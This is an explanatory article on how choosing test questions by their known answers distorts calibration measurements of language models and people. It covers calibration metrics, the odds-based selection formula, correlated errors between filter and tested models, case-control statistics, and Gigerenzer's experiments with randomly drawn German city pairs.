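# How question authors' knowledge of the answers skews calibration tests for AI

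## What does a calibration test measure, and what does it assume about its questions?

A calibration test checks whether a person or an AI system is right as often as the stated confidence implies. Someone who is 80% confident in each of a hundred answers should get about eighty right. Psychologists have run such tests on people since the 1970s. AI researchers now run them on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to find out how far users can rely on a model's stated confidence. The result depends on both the answerer and the questions the testers asked.

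A thought experiment in the comments under *Test Your Calibration!*, a forum post that lists online calibration quizzes, compares two quizzes that each have 20 questions about the temperature in some city on some date in the past year. Suppose each question asks for a range that the test-taker is 90% sure contains the true temperature. The first quiz's author picks cities and dates at random, while the second's picks them because they set record highs or lows. A test-taker who knows every city's climate perfectly always gives the range that covers nine days in ten at that time of year. About 18 of the 20 true temperatures fall inside these ranges on the first quiz, but almost none do on the second, because records are the most extreme temperatures a city has had. The first quiz therefore shows near-perfect calibration and the second shows overconfidence of almost 90 percentage points, even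 though the test-taker knows just as much in both cases and has no reason to answer differently unless they suspect that the author looked for records.

### The measures, on ten answers

Confidence is the probability, from 0 to 100%, that an answerer gives to their own answer being right. Calibration is the agreement between that figure and the share of answers that turn out right at that confidence. Suppose someone answers ten yes-or-no questions about whether a city was warmer than 20°C on a particular day:

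| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Confidence minus share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 0 points |
| 70% | 4 | 3 | 75% | −5 points |
| 90% | 4 | 2 | 50% | +40 points |

A calibration curve plots the share of correct answers against the stated confidence. With perfect calibration, every point lies on the diagonal. Here the 50% point is on the diagonal, the 70% point is slightly above it (mild underconfidence), and the 90% point is far below it (heavy overconfidence).

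The overconfidence score is mean confidence minus the share of right answers. In the table, mean confidence is (2 × 50 + 4 × 70 + 4 × 90) / 10 = 74% and the share right is 60%, so the score is +14 points. Psychologists have long used this measure. *Probabilistic Mental Models* (Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting, 1991) uses it to report results on people, and *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI. Across the six question sets in the 2026 paper, 11 models were on average 88% confident and 79% right, a score of +9 points.

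Errors in opposite directions cancel in the overconfidence score. Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids this by averaging the absolute sizes of the gaps, weighted by the number of answers behind each. For the table, that gives 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.4 × 40 = 18 points, four more than the overconfidence score, because the underconfidence at 70% now adds to the total instead of reducing it. Root mean square (RMS) calibration error squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. It comes to about 25.5 points here, nearly all of it due to the four answers at 90%.

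In symbols, let $n$ be the number of answers, $c_i$ the confidence in answer $i$, and $y_i$ equal 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Testers sort the answers into bins by confidence. Bin $b$ holds $n_b$ answers with mean confidence $\text{conf}_b$ and share right $\text{acc}_b$. Then:

$$\text{overconfidence score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i c_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i$$

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|$$

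$$\text{RMS calibration error} = \sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left(\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right)^2}$$

In the table each confidence level forms its own bin, but real answerers use dozens of different values, so the tester has to decide how to group them. Michael and colleagues used ten equal intervals and an eleventh bin for answers at exactly 100%. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out that the ECE changes with this choice. Figures from two papers with different bins are therefore not strictly comparable. The same is true of RMS calibration error, which Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) reported for their very hard academic test in *Humanity's Last Exam*, and which *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of proofs in theoretical computer science, adopted from them.

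*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) compared a model's stated chances of settling 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis with its actual results. The mean stated probability was 61.7%, and the model solved nine, or 10.3%, so its overconfidence score is about 51 points. The ECE is also about 51 points, because the model was overconfident in every confidence band and no gaps cancelled out in the overconfidence score. The top band, at 90%, held a single conjecture, which the model failed to solve. A 90-point gap on one problem out of 87 adds only about one point to the ECE, but a reader who looks only at the curve will see a steep drop at its right-hand end.

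None of these measures shows how accurate a model is. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives two extreme cases. A model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero, while a model that is always right and always reports 0% has the worst error possible. The measures also don't show whether a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Researchers measure this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. For the 87 conjectures it was 0.71, where 0.5 would be chance, so the model's confidence somewhat distinguished the problems it could solve from those it couldn't, even though its percentages were far too high. The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, reflects both calibration and this ability to separate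 right answers from wrong ones. Lower is better, and an answerer who says 50% every time scores 0.25. The conjecture-solving model scored 0.351.

### Where a model's confidence comes from

A language model, like a person, can give its confidence as a percentage. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, asked models for their best guess and their confidence in it as a percentage. They also measured confidence without asking for it, by putting the same question to a model 100 times and taking the frequency of its most common answer as the confidence. If a model names the same city in 75 of 100 attempts, its confidence by this method is 75%.

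The two methods can give different results for the same model on the same questions. All the models that Wei and colleagues tested overstated their confidence when asked for a percentage. But for OpenAI's o1-preview, the best calibrated of them, the frequency of an answer roughly matched its accuracy. A finding that a model is overconfident therefore applies only to the method used to measure its confidence.

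*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compares stated numbers and repeated sampling with two other methods: the probabilities that the model computes internally for each piece of text, and phrases that express certainty or doubt. As ffrench-Constant and colleagues note, the internal probabilities are often unavailable for commercial models. This is one reason tests of the leading systems so often use stated percentages.

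### What the questions stand for

A calibration test uses questions whose answers the tester already has, but its score matters because people will later rely on the model's confidence for questions they don't have answers to. The test therefore assumes that its questions are representative of those later questions, though reports seldom state this assumption.

*CALIBER* (2026) points out that a model can look well calibrated by giving its average accuracy as its confidence on every question. Suppose a model with no self-knowledge gets 60% of a test right and reports 60% confidence on every question. Its ECE is zero. If it gets only 30% right on a harder test and still reports 60%, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Its ECE on the first test was zero only because its fixed confidence matched its accuracy on those questions. Real models do better than this, but any model whose confidence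 falls less than its accuracy as questions get harder has the same problem to a smaller degree.

The safe way to meet the assumption is to define a population of questions in advance and draw from it at random, which gives a representative question set. In a selected question set, an author or a filter decides what goes in. Most AI benchmarks use selected sets. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 benchmarks for language models and describes the items in any benchmark as a sample from a much larger set of possible items. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks drew any of their items at random, and 7.0% drew all of them that way. Authors wrote new items by hand in 43.3% of the benchmarks.

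A selected set of questions can be easier or harder than the questions a model will face later. Bean and colleagues mention mathematics exams that forbid calculators, whose authors choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's results on such an exam would not predict its accuracy with larger numbers, and confidence that fits the exam could be too high for them. The 87 open conjectures are harder than most problems, since a problem counts as open only if nobody has yet solved it. A score of 51 points may be a fair guide for a mathematician deciding whether to trust the model on the next open conjecture, but it is a poor guide for a student with a problem sheet.

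Even the treatment of missing answers relies on the assumption. In *ConfidenceBench*, some models refused to answer certain questions, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored each refusal as a random guess at 25% confidence, the level of chance with four options. They reasoned that dropping the refusals would have favored the models that refuse most often on hard questions. This scoring is sensible, but it guards only against selection by the models answering the questions. One author wrote all 200 questions to expose particular kinds of failure.

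### Three ways in which the answers get in

Some mismatch between test questions and later use is probably unavoidable. The mismatch is worse when the people choosing the questions use their knowledge of the answers to do so, because they can then favour questions that a confident answerer will get wrong. This happens in three ways.

**Question authors pick facts that surprise them.** Gigerenzer and colleagues give the example of asking whether New York or Rome is farther north. The answer is Rome, but almost everyone gets it wrong, so the question is likely to appear in a general-knowledge test, while a comparison of Berlin with Rome is not. A person who reasons that colder cities tend to be farther north is using a good rule, but the author has picked a case where it fails.

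**Filters keep questions that models get wrong.** Before accepting a question for *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan and colleagues tried it on several leading models and rejected it if they answered correctly. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions for human reviewers. For their set of short factual questions, Wei and colleagues required only that at least one of four model answers be wrong. Tests built specifically to measure calibration can also favor questions that are hard for models. The question writers for *GRACE* (2025) learned which sentences gave models trouble and revised their work until the questions were hard enough for models but still answerable by people.

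**Researchers write forecasting questions after the event.** Waiting for outcomes is slow, so researchers often test a forecaster on past events as if the outcomes were still unknown. This is called backtesting. Some generate the questions from news reports. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) observe in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that the news favours things that happened and seldom reports the dull non-events that a forecaster would have had to consider at the time.

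### What hangs on the result

People who deploy a model want to know when they can use its answers without checking them. As ffrench-Constant and colleagues note, if the model's confidence is reliable, a system can send doubtful queries to a stronger model, decline to answer or ask a human to check. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a simple rule in which the model answers by itself when its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise hands the question to a person. Before applying the threshold, the operator corrects the model's raw percentages with a formula fitted to a separate set of test questions. The risk that matters is how often answers above the threshold are wrong on the questions that arrive in actual use.

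*Answer or Defer?* (2026), which tests the stated confidence of models that read brain scans, notes that earlier methods for deciding when to defer fit their scores on data resembling the data met in deployment. Suppose a hospital unknowingly breaks that condition by fitting its correction formula to a test set of scans that earlier models had misread. When its model reports 90% confidence, it is right nine times in ten on ordinary scans but only half the time on the test set. The formula therefore turns every 90% into 50%. If the hospital accepts one error in ten, radiologists end up rereading scans that the model could have handled within that limit. If the test set had instead contained mostly textbook cases, the threshold would look safer than it is, and wrong readings would go out unchecked.

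## How does choosing questions by their answers change a calibration curve?

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions with 90% confidence, getting 900 right and 100 wrong. A tester keeps all 100 questions it got wrong but only 225 of the 900 it got right. On the resulting test, the model is right on 225 of 325 questions, or 69%. Its confidence on each question is still 90%, so it looks overconfident by 21 percentage points.

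### The formula

The same count works at any confidence. Let $p$ be the confidence of a calibrated answerer, so that a share $p$ of the answers at that level is right. The tester keeps a question with probability $s_1$ if the answer is right and $s_0$ if it is wrong. Of the original questions, a share $p\,s_1$ is then both right and in the test, and a share $(1-p)\,s_0$ is both wrong and in the test. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in light of new information (here, that the question made it into the test), gives:

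$$\text{accuracy on kept questions} = \frac{p\,s_1}{p\,s_1 + (1-p)\,s_0}$$

In *When is Undersampling Effective in Unbalanced Classification Tasks?*, Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi derive this equation for a different purpose. Fraudulent transactions are so rare that researchers often discard most of the genuine ones before training a fraud detector. Discarding them makes fraud look more common than it is, just as discarding right answers makes errors look more common.

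The formula is simpler in odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. A confidence of 80% is odds of 4 to 1. Selection divides these odds by the selection ratio $k = s_0/s_1$:

$$\text{odds on kept questions} = \frac{1}{k}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Only the ratio matters. A tester who keeps every wrong answer and a quarter of the right ones moves the curve exactly as far as one who keeps 4% of the wrong answers and 1% of the right ones. A high rejection rate is therefore harmless in itself. The table shows how often a perfectly calibrated answerer is right after selection:

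| Stated confidence | Selection ratio 2 | Selection ratio 4 | Selection ratio 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 20% | 5% |
| 60% | 43% | 27% | 7% |
| 70% | 54% | 37% | 10% |
| 80% | 67% | 50% | 17% |
| 90% | 82% | 69% | 31% |
| 95% | 90% | 83% | 49% |
| 99% | 98% | 96% | 83% |

In the hospital example, where answers at 90% confidence were right only half the time on previously misread scans, the ratio was nine.

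The gap between confidence and accuracy is widest at $p = \sqrt{k}/(\sqrt{k}+1)$, where it reaches $(\sqrt{k}-1)/(\sqrt{k}+1)$. With a ratio of 4, the widest gap is 33 points, at 67% confidence. With a ratio of 20, it is 63 points, at 82% confidence. Selection has less effect on accuracy when confidence is very close to 100%. If a model is right on only 70% of the answers it gives with 99% confidence, the ratio would have to be about 42 for selection alone to explain the result.

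Selection also changes the summary scores. Suppose the model answers 400 questions at 60% confidence, 200 at 80% and 400 at 90%, and that its mean confidence and accuracy are both 76%. A tester with a selection ratio of 4 keeps every question the model got wrong and a quarter of those it got right. That leaves 430 questions, of which the model got 190 right, or 44%. Mean confidence on these is 73%, so the overconfidence score is +29 points. The expected calibration error is also 29 points, because confidence exceeds accuracy at every level. Mean confidence fell from 76% to 73% because wrong answers are more common at low confidence, so the tester kept a larger share of the low-confidence questions. The model's confidence in each answer is the same as before, so the fall is not a sign that it partly adjusted to a harder test.

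In the extreme case, the tester keeps only the questions the model got wrong. Accuracy is then zero at every confidence level, so the overconfidence score and the expected calibration error both equal the mean stated confidence. For the same model, 240 questions would remain and the measured error would be 68 points. The model could score well only by reporting close to 0% confidence on every question, which would make its stated confidence useless on ordinary questions.

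A ratio below one makes a calibrated model look underconfident. If the tester is four times as likely to keep right answers as wrong ones, answers at 60% confidence turn out right 86% of the time.

### When selection leaves the curve alone

The curve stays the same if, at each level of confidence, right and wrong answers are equally likely to enter the test, meaning the selection ratio is one. If the ratio is one at 60% confidence and four at 90%, only the 90% point moves.

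Choosing questions at random, or by the model's confidence alone, does not distort the calibration curve. Suppose a calibrated model answers 700 questions at 90% confidence, 200 at 70% and 100 at 50%, so that it is right on 82% overall. If a tester draws 100 questions at random from each level, the model's accuracy and mean confidence both fall to 70%, and all three points stay on the diagonal. In *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, King and Zeng (2001) give the general rule for statistical models that predict a yes-or-no outcome. Researchers may sample as unevenly as they like on the variables used for prediction, but they must correct for sampling on the outcome. In a calibration test, confidence is the predictor and being right is the outcome.

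In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, a study of how far people trust AI answers, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) chose questions by the models' confidence. They recorded the confidence of two older models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. For each model they then picked 350 questions spread roughly evenly over four confidence bands, with fewer in the lowest because confidence was seldom that low. GPT-3.5 answered 55% of its set correctly and PaLM2 50%. These percentages depend on the even spread, so they are a poor guide to accuracy on all 14,042 questions. Both models were overconfident on the questions picked for them. The even spread can't have caused that, but using only ten of the 57 subjects could have contributed.

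Choosing questions by subject can change the calibration curve even if the tester never looks at the answers. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to each of 100 history questions and 100 astronomy questions, and gets 95 of the history questions and 65 of the astronomy questions right. Over both subjects it is right on 160 of 200, so it is perfectly calibrated at 80%. A tester who happens to use only astronomy finds 65% accuracy and 15 points of overconfidence, because that choice keeps 35 of the 40 wrong answers but only 65 of the 160 right ones, a selection ratio of about 2.2. Choosing by topic is safe only if the model is calibrated within each topic. However, 65% is the right figure for an astronomer who plans to use the model.

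The difficulty of the chosen questions has a similar effect. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) show in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* that a model's average score depends on how a benchmark spreads its questions from easy to hard. Ten of the 25 popular benchmarks they analysed were far from an even spread. A hard test leaves the curve on the diagonal only if the model's confidence falls along with its accuracy.

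Even selection that leaves the curve unchanged can alter the summary scores of a miscalibrated model. A 20-point gap between confidence and accuracy in a tenth of the answers adds 2 points to the expected calibration error. If a tester evens out the confidence levels and that group becomes a third of the test, the same gap adds almost 7 points.

### When a different model does the filtering

Benchmark builders often filter questions with one model and then test another. If they keep only the questions the filter model gets wrong, $s_0$ is the chance that the filter model is wrong when the tested model is wrong, and $s_1$ is the same chance when the tested model is right. If the two models' errors are unrelated, $s_0$ and $s_1$ are equal and the filtering causes no bias. If the models always fail on the same questions, the tested model gets every remaining question wrong.

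Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the algebra needed for the cases in between. They study pairs of models that judge the same claims, but their identity holds for any two kinds of error. If the filter model is wrong with probability $e_F$, the tested model with probability $e_T$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, then:

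$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e_F\,e_T + \rho\sqrt{e_F(1-e_F)\,e_T(1-e_T)}$$

Dividing this by $e_F$ gives the tested model's error rate on the filtered set. Take 1,000 questions that the tested model answers with 80% confidence, and suppose each model gets 200 of them wrong. The filter keeps the 200 that the filter model got wrong:

| Correlation of errors | Both models wrong | Only the filter model wrong | Tested model's accuracy on the kept 200 | Selection ratio |
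|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 160 | 80% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 56 | 144 | 72% | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 120 | 80 | 40% | 6 |
| 1 | 200 | 0 | 0% | infinite |

With low overlap the tested model looks 8 points overconfident, and with high overlap 40 points.

Published correlations are closer to the high case. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured an average correlation of 0.46 between pairs drawn from 15 models on a mix of four older benchmarks, and 0.38 on a harder one. In the example, these values would give accuracies of 43% and 50%. Using a filter model from a different family (a line of related models) helps somewhat. Gorbett and colleagues read models' judgments from internal activity instead of text and found that errors correlated at 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. That difference would raise accuracy in the example from 51% to 59%, still 21 points below the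 stated confidence.

These figures probably overstate the effect on a calibration curve, because they cover whole benchmarks instead of answers given with the same confidence. Two models can fail on the same questions because those questions are hard for both. If the tested model recognises that they are hard and reports 50% confidence, the filter raises the share of its answers given at 50%, but those answers may still be right half the time. The curve moves only if the models share errors that the tested model's confidence doesn't already reflect.

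Still, the errors of leading models can overlap heavily. In *FinGREAT* (2026), a benchmark in which models classify passages from financial documents, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were equally accurate on 483 passages. Together they misclassified 43, including 27 that both got wrong, so each made 35 errors. If a tester had kept only the passages that one model misclassified, the other would have been right on 8 of 35, or 23%, compared with 93% on the full set. The selection ratio is about 43, averaged over all levels of confidence. Some of the shared errors may come from ambiguous passages.

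A filter model much weaker than the tested one distorts the calibration curve less, because two models can't share more errors than the better one makes. If the filter model gets 900 of the 1,000 questions wrong, the filter keeps all 900, and the tested model got at most 200 of them wrong. The tested model's accuracy on the kept questions is therefore at least 78%, close to the stated 80%.

Filters that require several models to fail are harder to analyse. On a set of 330 competition mathematics problems, Chen found that every model in a larger pool of 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems. A standard statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted only 2.3%. Some problems are too hard for nearly every model, and a filter that keeps only the problems all its models fail will select a high proportion of these. The bias for the next model can therefore be larger than pairwise correlations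 suggest.

Selection bias depends on whether models fail on the same questions, whichever wrong option they pick. Research on "correlated errors" often measures how frequently models pick the same wrong option when they fail together, which doesn't fit into these calculations. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models were both wrong on one collection of four-option questions, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% for random choice among the wrong options. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) calls this "error agreement" and calls failing on the same questions "joint failure". The two can differ widely. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed on a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time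 on average, yet at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions.

### Errors that disappear on a second attempt

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a filter that uses a single attempt catches two kinds of error. Some errors come from a stable false belief, such as the common one that New York is farther north than Rome, and recur on every attempt. Others happen by chance on questions the model often gets right.

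Suppose the filter model is also the tested model, and it reports 80% confidence on 1,000 questions. It always gets 700 of them right, always gets 100 wrong, and has an even chance on each attempt at the other 200. On average it gets 800 right, so it is calibrated. Filtering out the questions it gets right on one attempt leaves the 100 it always gets wrong and about 100 of the uncertain ones. When the tester asks these 200 again, the model gets about 50 right. Its accuracy is about 25%, well above zero but far below 80%.

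More generally, let $V$ be the variance, across questions at confidence $p$, of the model's chance of answering correctly on a single attempt. If separate attempts at a question are independent, then:

$$\text{accuracy on a second attempt} = p - \frac{V}{1-p}$$

If every question has the same 80% chance of success, the variance $V$ is zero and accuracy returns to 80%. If the model gets some questions right every time and the rest wrong every time, accuracy stays at zero. In the example, $V$ is 0.11, which gives an accuracy of 25%. The same formula works when a separate model filters the questions, if $V$ is replaced by the covariance between the two models' chances of success and $1-p$ by the filter model's error rate.

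Requiring repeated failure makes the bias worse. If the tester keeps only questions that the model gets wrong three times in a row, the 100 hopeless questions and about 25 of the uncertain ones remain, and accuracy on a fresh attempt falls to 10%. The remaining questions are more reliably difficult, which helps the benchmark builder, but the filter also removes more of the correct answers that would have supported the model's confidence.

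Telling stable errors from unlucky ones takes many attempts. Sun and colleagues ran models up to 32 times on each question to estimate the models' success rates. Even with 32 attempts per question, a model would fail every attempt on about 3% of the questions it has a one-in-ten chance of answering correctly.

This partial recovery is regression to the mean, which Francis Galton described in the 1880s using the heights of parents and their adult children. When people select cases for an extreme result and measure them again, the second result tends to be closer to the average, because luck helped make the first one extreme.

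### Older versions of the same result

Epidemiologists have long chosen study participants by outcome deliberately. In a case-control study of a rare disease, they may recruit a few hundred patients and a similar number of healthy people, although patients are a tiny share of the population. The share of sick people in the study therefore doesn't show how common the disease is, but comparisons between groups, such as smokers and non-smokers, can still be valid. Sampling multiplies the odds of disease by the same factor in both groups, so the ratio of their odds stays the same.

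*On the Semi-Parametric Efficiency of Logistic Regression under Case-Control Sampling* (Breslow, Robins and Wellner, 2000) traces this property of odds ratios to a 1951 paper by Jerome Cornfield. In 1972 J. A. Anderson showed that researchers could fit an ordinary logistic regression, which predicts the logarithm of the odds, to case-control data as though they had sampled at random. His proof covered only categorical predictors. *Logistic Disease Incidence Models and Case-Control Studies* (Prentice and Pyke, 1979) extended it to predictors of any kind. This method gives valid estimates of the predictors' effects, and only the constant term is wrong.

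A calibration curve can be written in the same form:

$$\ln(\text{odds of being right}) = a + b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For a calibrated answerer, $a$ is 0 and $b$ is 1. Selection with a constant ratio $k$ changes $a$ to $-\ln k$ and leaves $b$ at 1. With a ratio of 4, the line drops by 1.39. AUROC also stays the same, because the tester removes the same fraction of right answers at every confidence level. A selected test can therefore accurately measure how well a model separates its right answers from its wrong ones but badly misstate its overconfidence.

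Machine learning researchers ran into the problem when they trained classifiers on data with artificial class proportions. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, consider a diagnostic model trained on equal numbers of sick and healthy people. If only 10% of real patients have the disease, an output of 80% should become 31%, which again means dividing the odds by nine. In a simulation where one class made up 10% of cases, this correction raised a neural network's accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0%. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, warn that Platt's scaling, a standard recalibration method, may be suitable for such data only if it would also have worked on the full data.

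Saerens and colleagues assume that whoever built the training set chose examples by class alone. In a calibration test, this means that the selection ratio is the same at every confidence level. Question authors may well break that assumption, because an author looking for surprising facts will prefer questions that people confidently get wrong. Suppose the ratio is 2 at 60% confidence and 20 at 90%. A calibrated answerer is then right on 43% of the 60% answers and only 31% of the 90% answers, so the curve slopes downward and accuracy appears to fall as confidence rises.

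King and Zeng describe a related problem, in which a researcher compares liver cancer patients from a local hospital with healthy people from the whole country. The two groups differ in their health, but also in their access to doctors and their willingness to see them. A calibration test would have the same flaw if it took wrong answers from user complaints and right answers from a school exam.

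With proper sampling, the correction also needs the share of positive outcomes in the full population. King and Zeng's main example is war. Of 303,814 yearly records of pairs of countries, only 1,042 involved a war, so a researcher can study all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful records. Since the true frequency of war is known, the researcher can work out how far the sampling moved the constant term and move it back. A calibration tester could do the same by comparing the model's accuracy before and after selection. In the earlier example, the fall from 76% to 44% implies a ratio of 4.

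The correction is impossible without that information. Breslow and colleagues note that case-control data alone can't identify the constant term, so in a calibration test, a perfectly calibrated model on questions selected with a ratio of 4 can produce the same curve as an overconfident model on a random sample. Adding more questions from the same filter won't distinguish the two. The tester needs the model's results on the questions the filter rejected, or at least on a random sample of them.

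## What did studies of people find when questions were drawn at random?

Psychologists' early studies of confidence used selected general-knowledge questions, and people's average confidence usually exceeded their accuracy. Many researchers blamed a flaw in reasoning, such as looking only for evidence that supports one's first answer. In the early 1990s, other psychologists began drawing questions at random from a defined population, and most of the overconfidence disappeared. Researchers then argued about how much was left, and whether the rest had disappeared because the questions were random or because they were easy.

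### Cues that usually work

Gigerenzer and colleagues based their experiments on a theory of how people answer questions such as "Which city has more inhabitants, Heidelberg or Bonn?" In this theory, people first try to answer from memory. Someone who recalls that Heidelberg has between 100,000 and 200,000 inhabitants and Bonn more than 290,000 can answer "Bonn" with 100% confidence. People can sometimes use simple logic too. For example, someone who knows that Polish cars carry the letters PL can work out that a car with a P comes from Portugal.

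When memory and logic fail, the person looks for a cue, a fact that tends to go with city size. In West Germany, one good cue was whether a city had a club in the Bundesliga, the top football league, which had only 18 teams. Gigerenzer and colleagues checked this cue for all cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants in the 1988/89 season. In pairs where only one city had a club, that city was larger 91% of the time. Other cues include whether a city is a state capital, how short its license plate code is (big cities usually have a single letter) and whether the person has heard of it at all.

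According to the theory, people check cues from most to least reliable and stop at the first one that distinguishes the two cities. That cue determines both their answer and their confidence. For example, someone who relies on the football cue picks the city with the club and is 91% confident. If no cue distinguishes the cities, the person guesses and reports 50% confidence.

The theory assumes that people have learned from experience how often each cue is right. Gigerenzer and colleagues call this a bold assumption, though they cite research suggesting people register frequencies almost automatically. If the assumption holds, people should be well calibrated on a random sample of questions from a familiar subject.

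A quiz writer can make a well-calibrated person look overconfident through the choice of questions. Consider 1,000 pairs of cities in which the football cue applies. The cue gives the right answer for 910 pairs and the wrong one for 90, where the smaller city has a club in the top league and the larger city has none. Suppose the writer uses all 90 exceptions, because they make good quiz questions, and only 180 of the ordinary pairs. A contestant who relies on the cue is still 91% confident but now gets 180 of 270 questions right, or 67%, and so looks overconfident by 24 points. The selection ratio is about five, because the writer used every exception but only about a fifth of the ordinary pairs.

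Testers can also select misleading cases by accident. In a 1980 study by Robyn Dawes, people judged which of two tones was longer. They were almost perfectly calibrated when the second tone was longer and heavily overconfident when the first was. Gigerenzer and colleagues point to a known illusion in which the more recent tone seems longer. The trials in which the first tone was longer therefore worked like trick questions.

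### German cities and general knowledge

For their first experiment, Gigerenzer and colleagues listed the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, drew 25 at random and used all 300 possible pairs. Eighty students at the University of Konstanz said which city in each pair was larger. They also answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether the zipper dates from before or after 1920. After each answer, they marked one of seven levels of confidence from 50% to 100%.

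On the general-knowledge questions, the students were 66.7% confident on average and 52.9% right, so they were overconfident by 13.8 points. On the random city pairs, they were 70.8% confident and 71.7% right, so they were underconfident by 0.9 points. When they said they were certain, they were right 72.4% of the time on general knowledge and 90.8% on the cities.

The last figure shows that the students' calibration on the city questions was still imperfect. They were overconfident when they reported high confidence and underconfident when they reported low confidence, and the two errors cancelled in the average.

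Gigerenzer and colleagues also tried two standard remedies. They warned half of the students that people tend to overestimate their knowledge, and offered half of the students a prize of 20 marks or a bottle of French champagne for the best performance. The warning made no difference. The prize made the students slightly more confident but no more accurate.

In a second experiment, 97 new students answered the same kind of general-knowledge questions and 210 city pairs made from a new random draw of 21 cities. This time the instructions stressed that X% of all answers given a probability of X% should be right. Overconfidence was 15.4 points on general knowledge and 2.8 points on the cities. Of the 97 students, 92 were overconfident on general knowledge and 60 on the cities, somewhat more than the half expected if over- and underconfidence were equally common. A little overconfidence probably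 remained with the randomly drawn cities. Among students who could use the whole scale from 0 to 100%, overconfidence on the cities was 3.7 points, about three times its standard error.

After each block of 50 questions, the students also estimated how many they had got right. In the first experiment, these estimates were only about one question too low on general knowledge, where the students' confidence in single answers was far too high. On the city questions, where their confidence was about right on average, they underestimated their score by about nine questions in 50. Gigerenzer and colleagues explain this with a story about two wine tasters. One serves the other a bottle from his cellar and asks where the grapes grew. The guest can judge each wine by the usual signs, but he knows that his host likes to pick odd bottles, so he expects to be right less often than those signs suggest.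 Similarly, the students seem to have expected a typical quiz, even when the questions were drawn at random. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who disagreed with Gigerenzer about much else, accepted that people's estimates of their total score tend to be low, according to passages quoted in Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*.

In Sweden in 1994, Peter Juslin compared informally chosen questions with random ones. People got 62.8% of the informally chosen questions right and 76.2% of the random ones, according to Koriat's *When Reality Is Out of Focus*. Overconfidence on the random questions was again close to zero.

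The choice of questions also affects findings about hindsight bias, the tendency, after learning an answer, to exaggerate how likely one would have been to know it. Winman (1997), in *The Importance of Item Selection in "Knew‐It‐All‐Along" Studies of General Knowledge*, found that the questions that made people overconfident beforehand also produced more hindsight bias afterwards. In his random sample, almost twice as many questions showed the reverse of the bias as showed the bias. The bias disappeared completely when he used random questions and had the same people judge them with and without hindsight, but he still found an effect on confidence when he compared different groups of people.

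### Were the random questions just easier?

In 1992 Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky offered a simpler explanation, which was that the city questions were easier. Psychologists had known since the 1970s that people tend to be overconfident on hard sets of questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. In the German experiment people got 72% of the city questions right but only 53% of the general-knowledge questions. Difficulty alone might therefore explain the difference in overconfidence, regardless of whether the questions were drawn at random.

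Griffin and Tversky also asked people in their own study to compare US states by population, voting rate and level of education. People got 68%, 51% and 49% of these comparisons right, and their mean confidence was higher than their accuracy. Guessing would give 50%, so people did no better than chance on voting rate and education. Someone who recognized this would have reported 50% confidence on every comparison in those two topics.

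This is ordinary overconfidence, and it counts against the view that random sampling always removes it. A defender of the cue theory can reply that most people have no experience of how voting rates vary between states, so they haven't learned which cues work. But that reply is only convincing if researchers decide which topics count as familiar before they see the results.

The choice of topic also matters. A researcher who draws states at random has still chosen to ask about voting rates rather than some easier subject. Choosing a topic can move the calibration curve even if every question within it is drawn at random, as the astronomy example in the previous section showed. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) point out in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* that the same method would find underconfidence every time if the researcher kept picking topics on which people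 get nearly everything right.

As a check on difficulty, Gigerenzer and colleagues matched each of the 50 general-knowledge questions with one of their city pairs that was equally hard. The students were just as overconfident on these pairs as on the general-knowledge questions. This rules out the subject matter as the cause, but it can't separate selection from difficulty, because picking city pairs that many students got wrong is selection on the answer and also makes the test harder.

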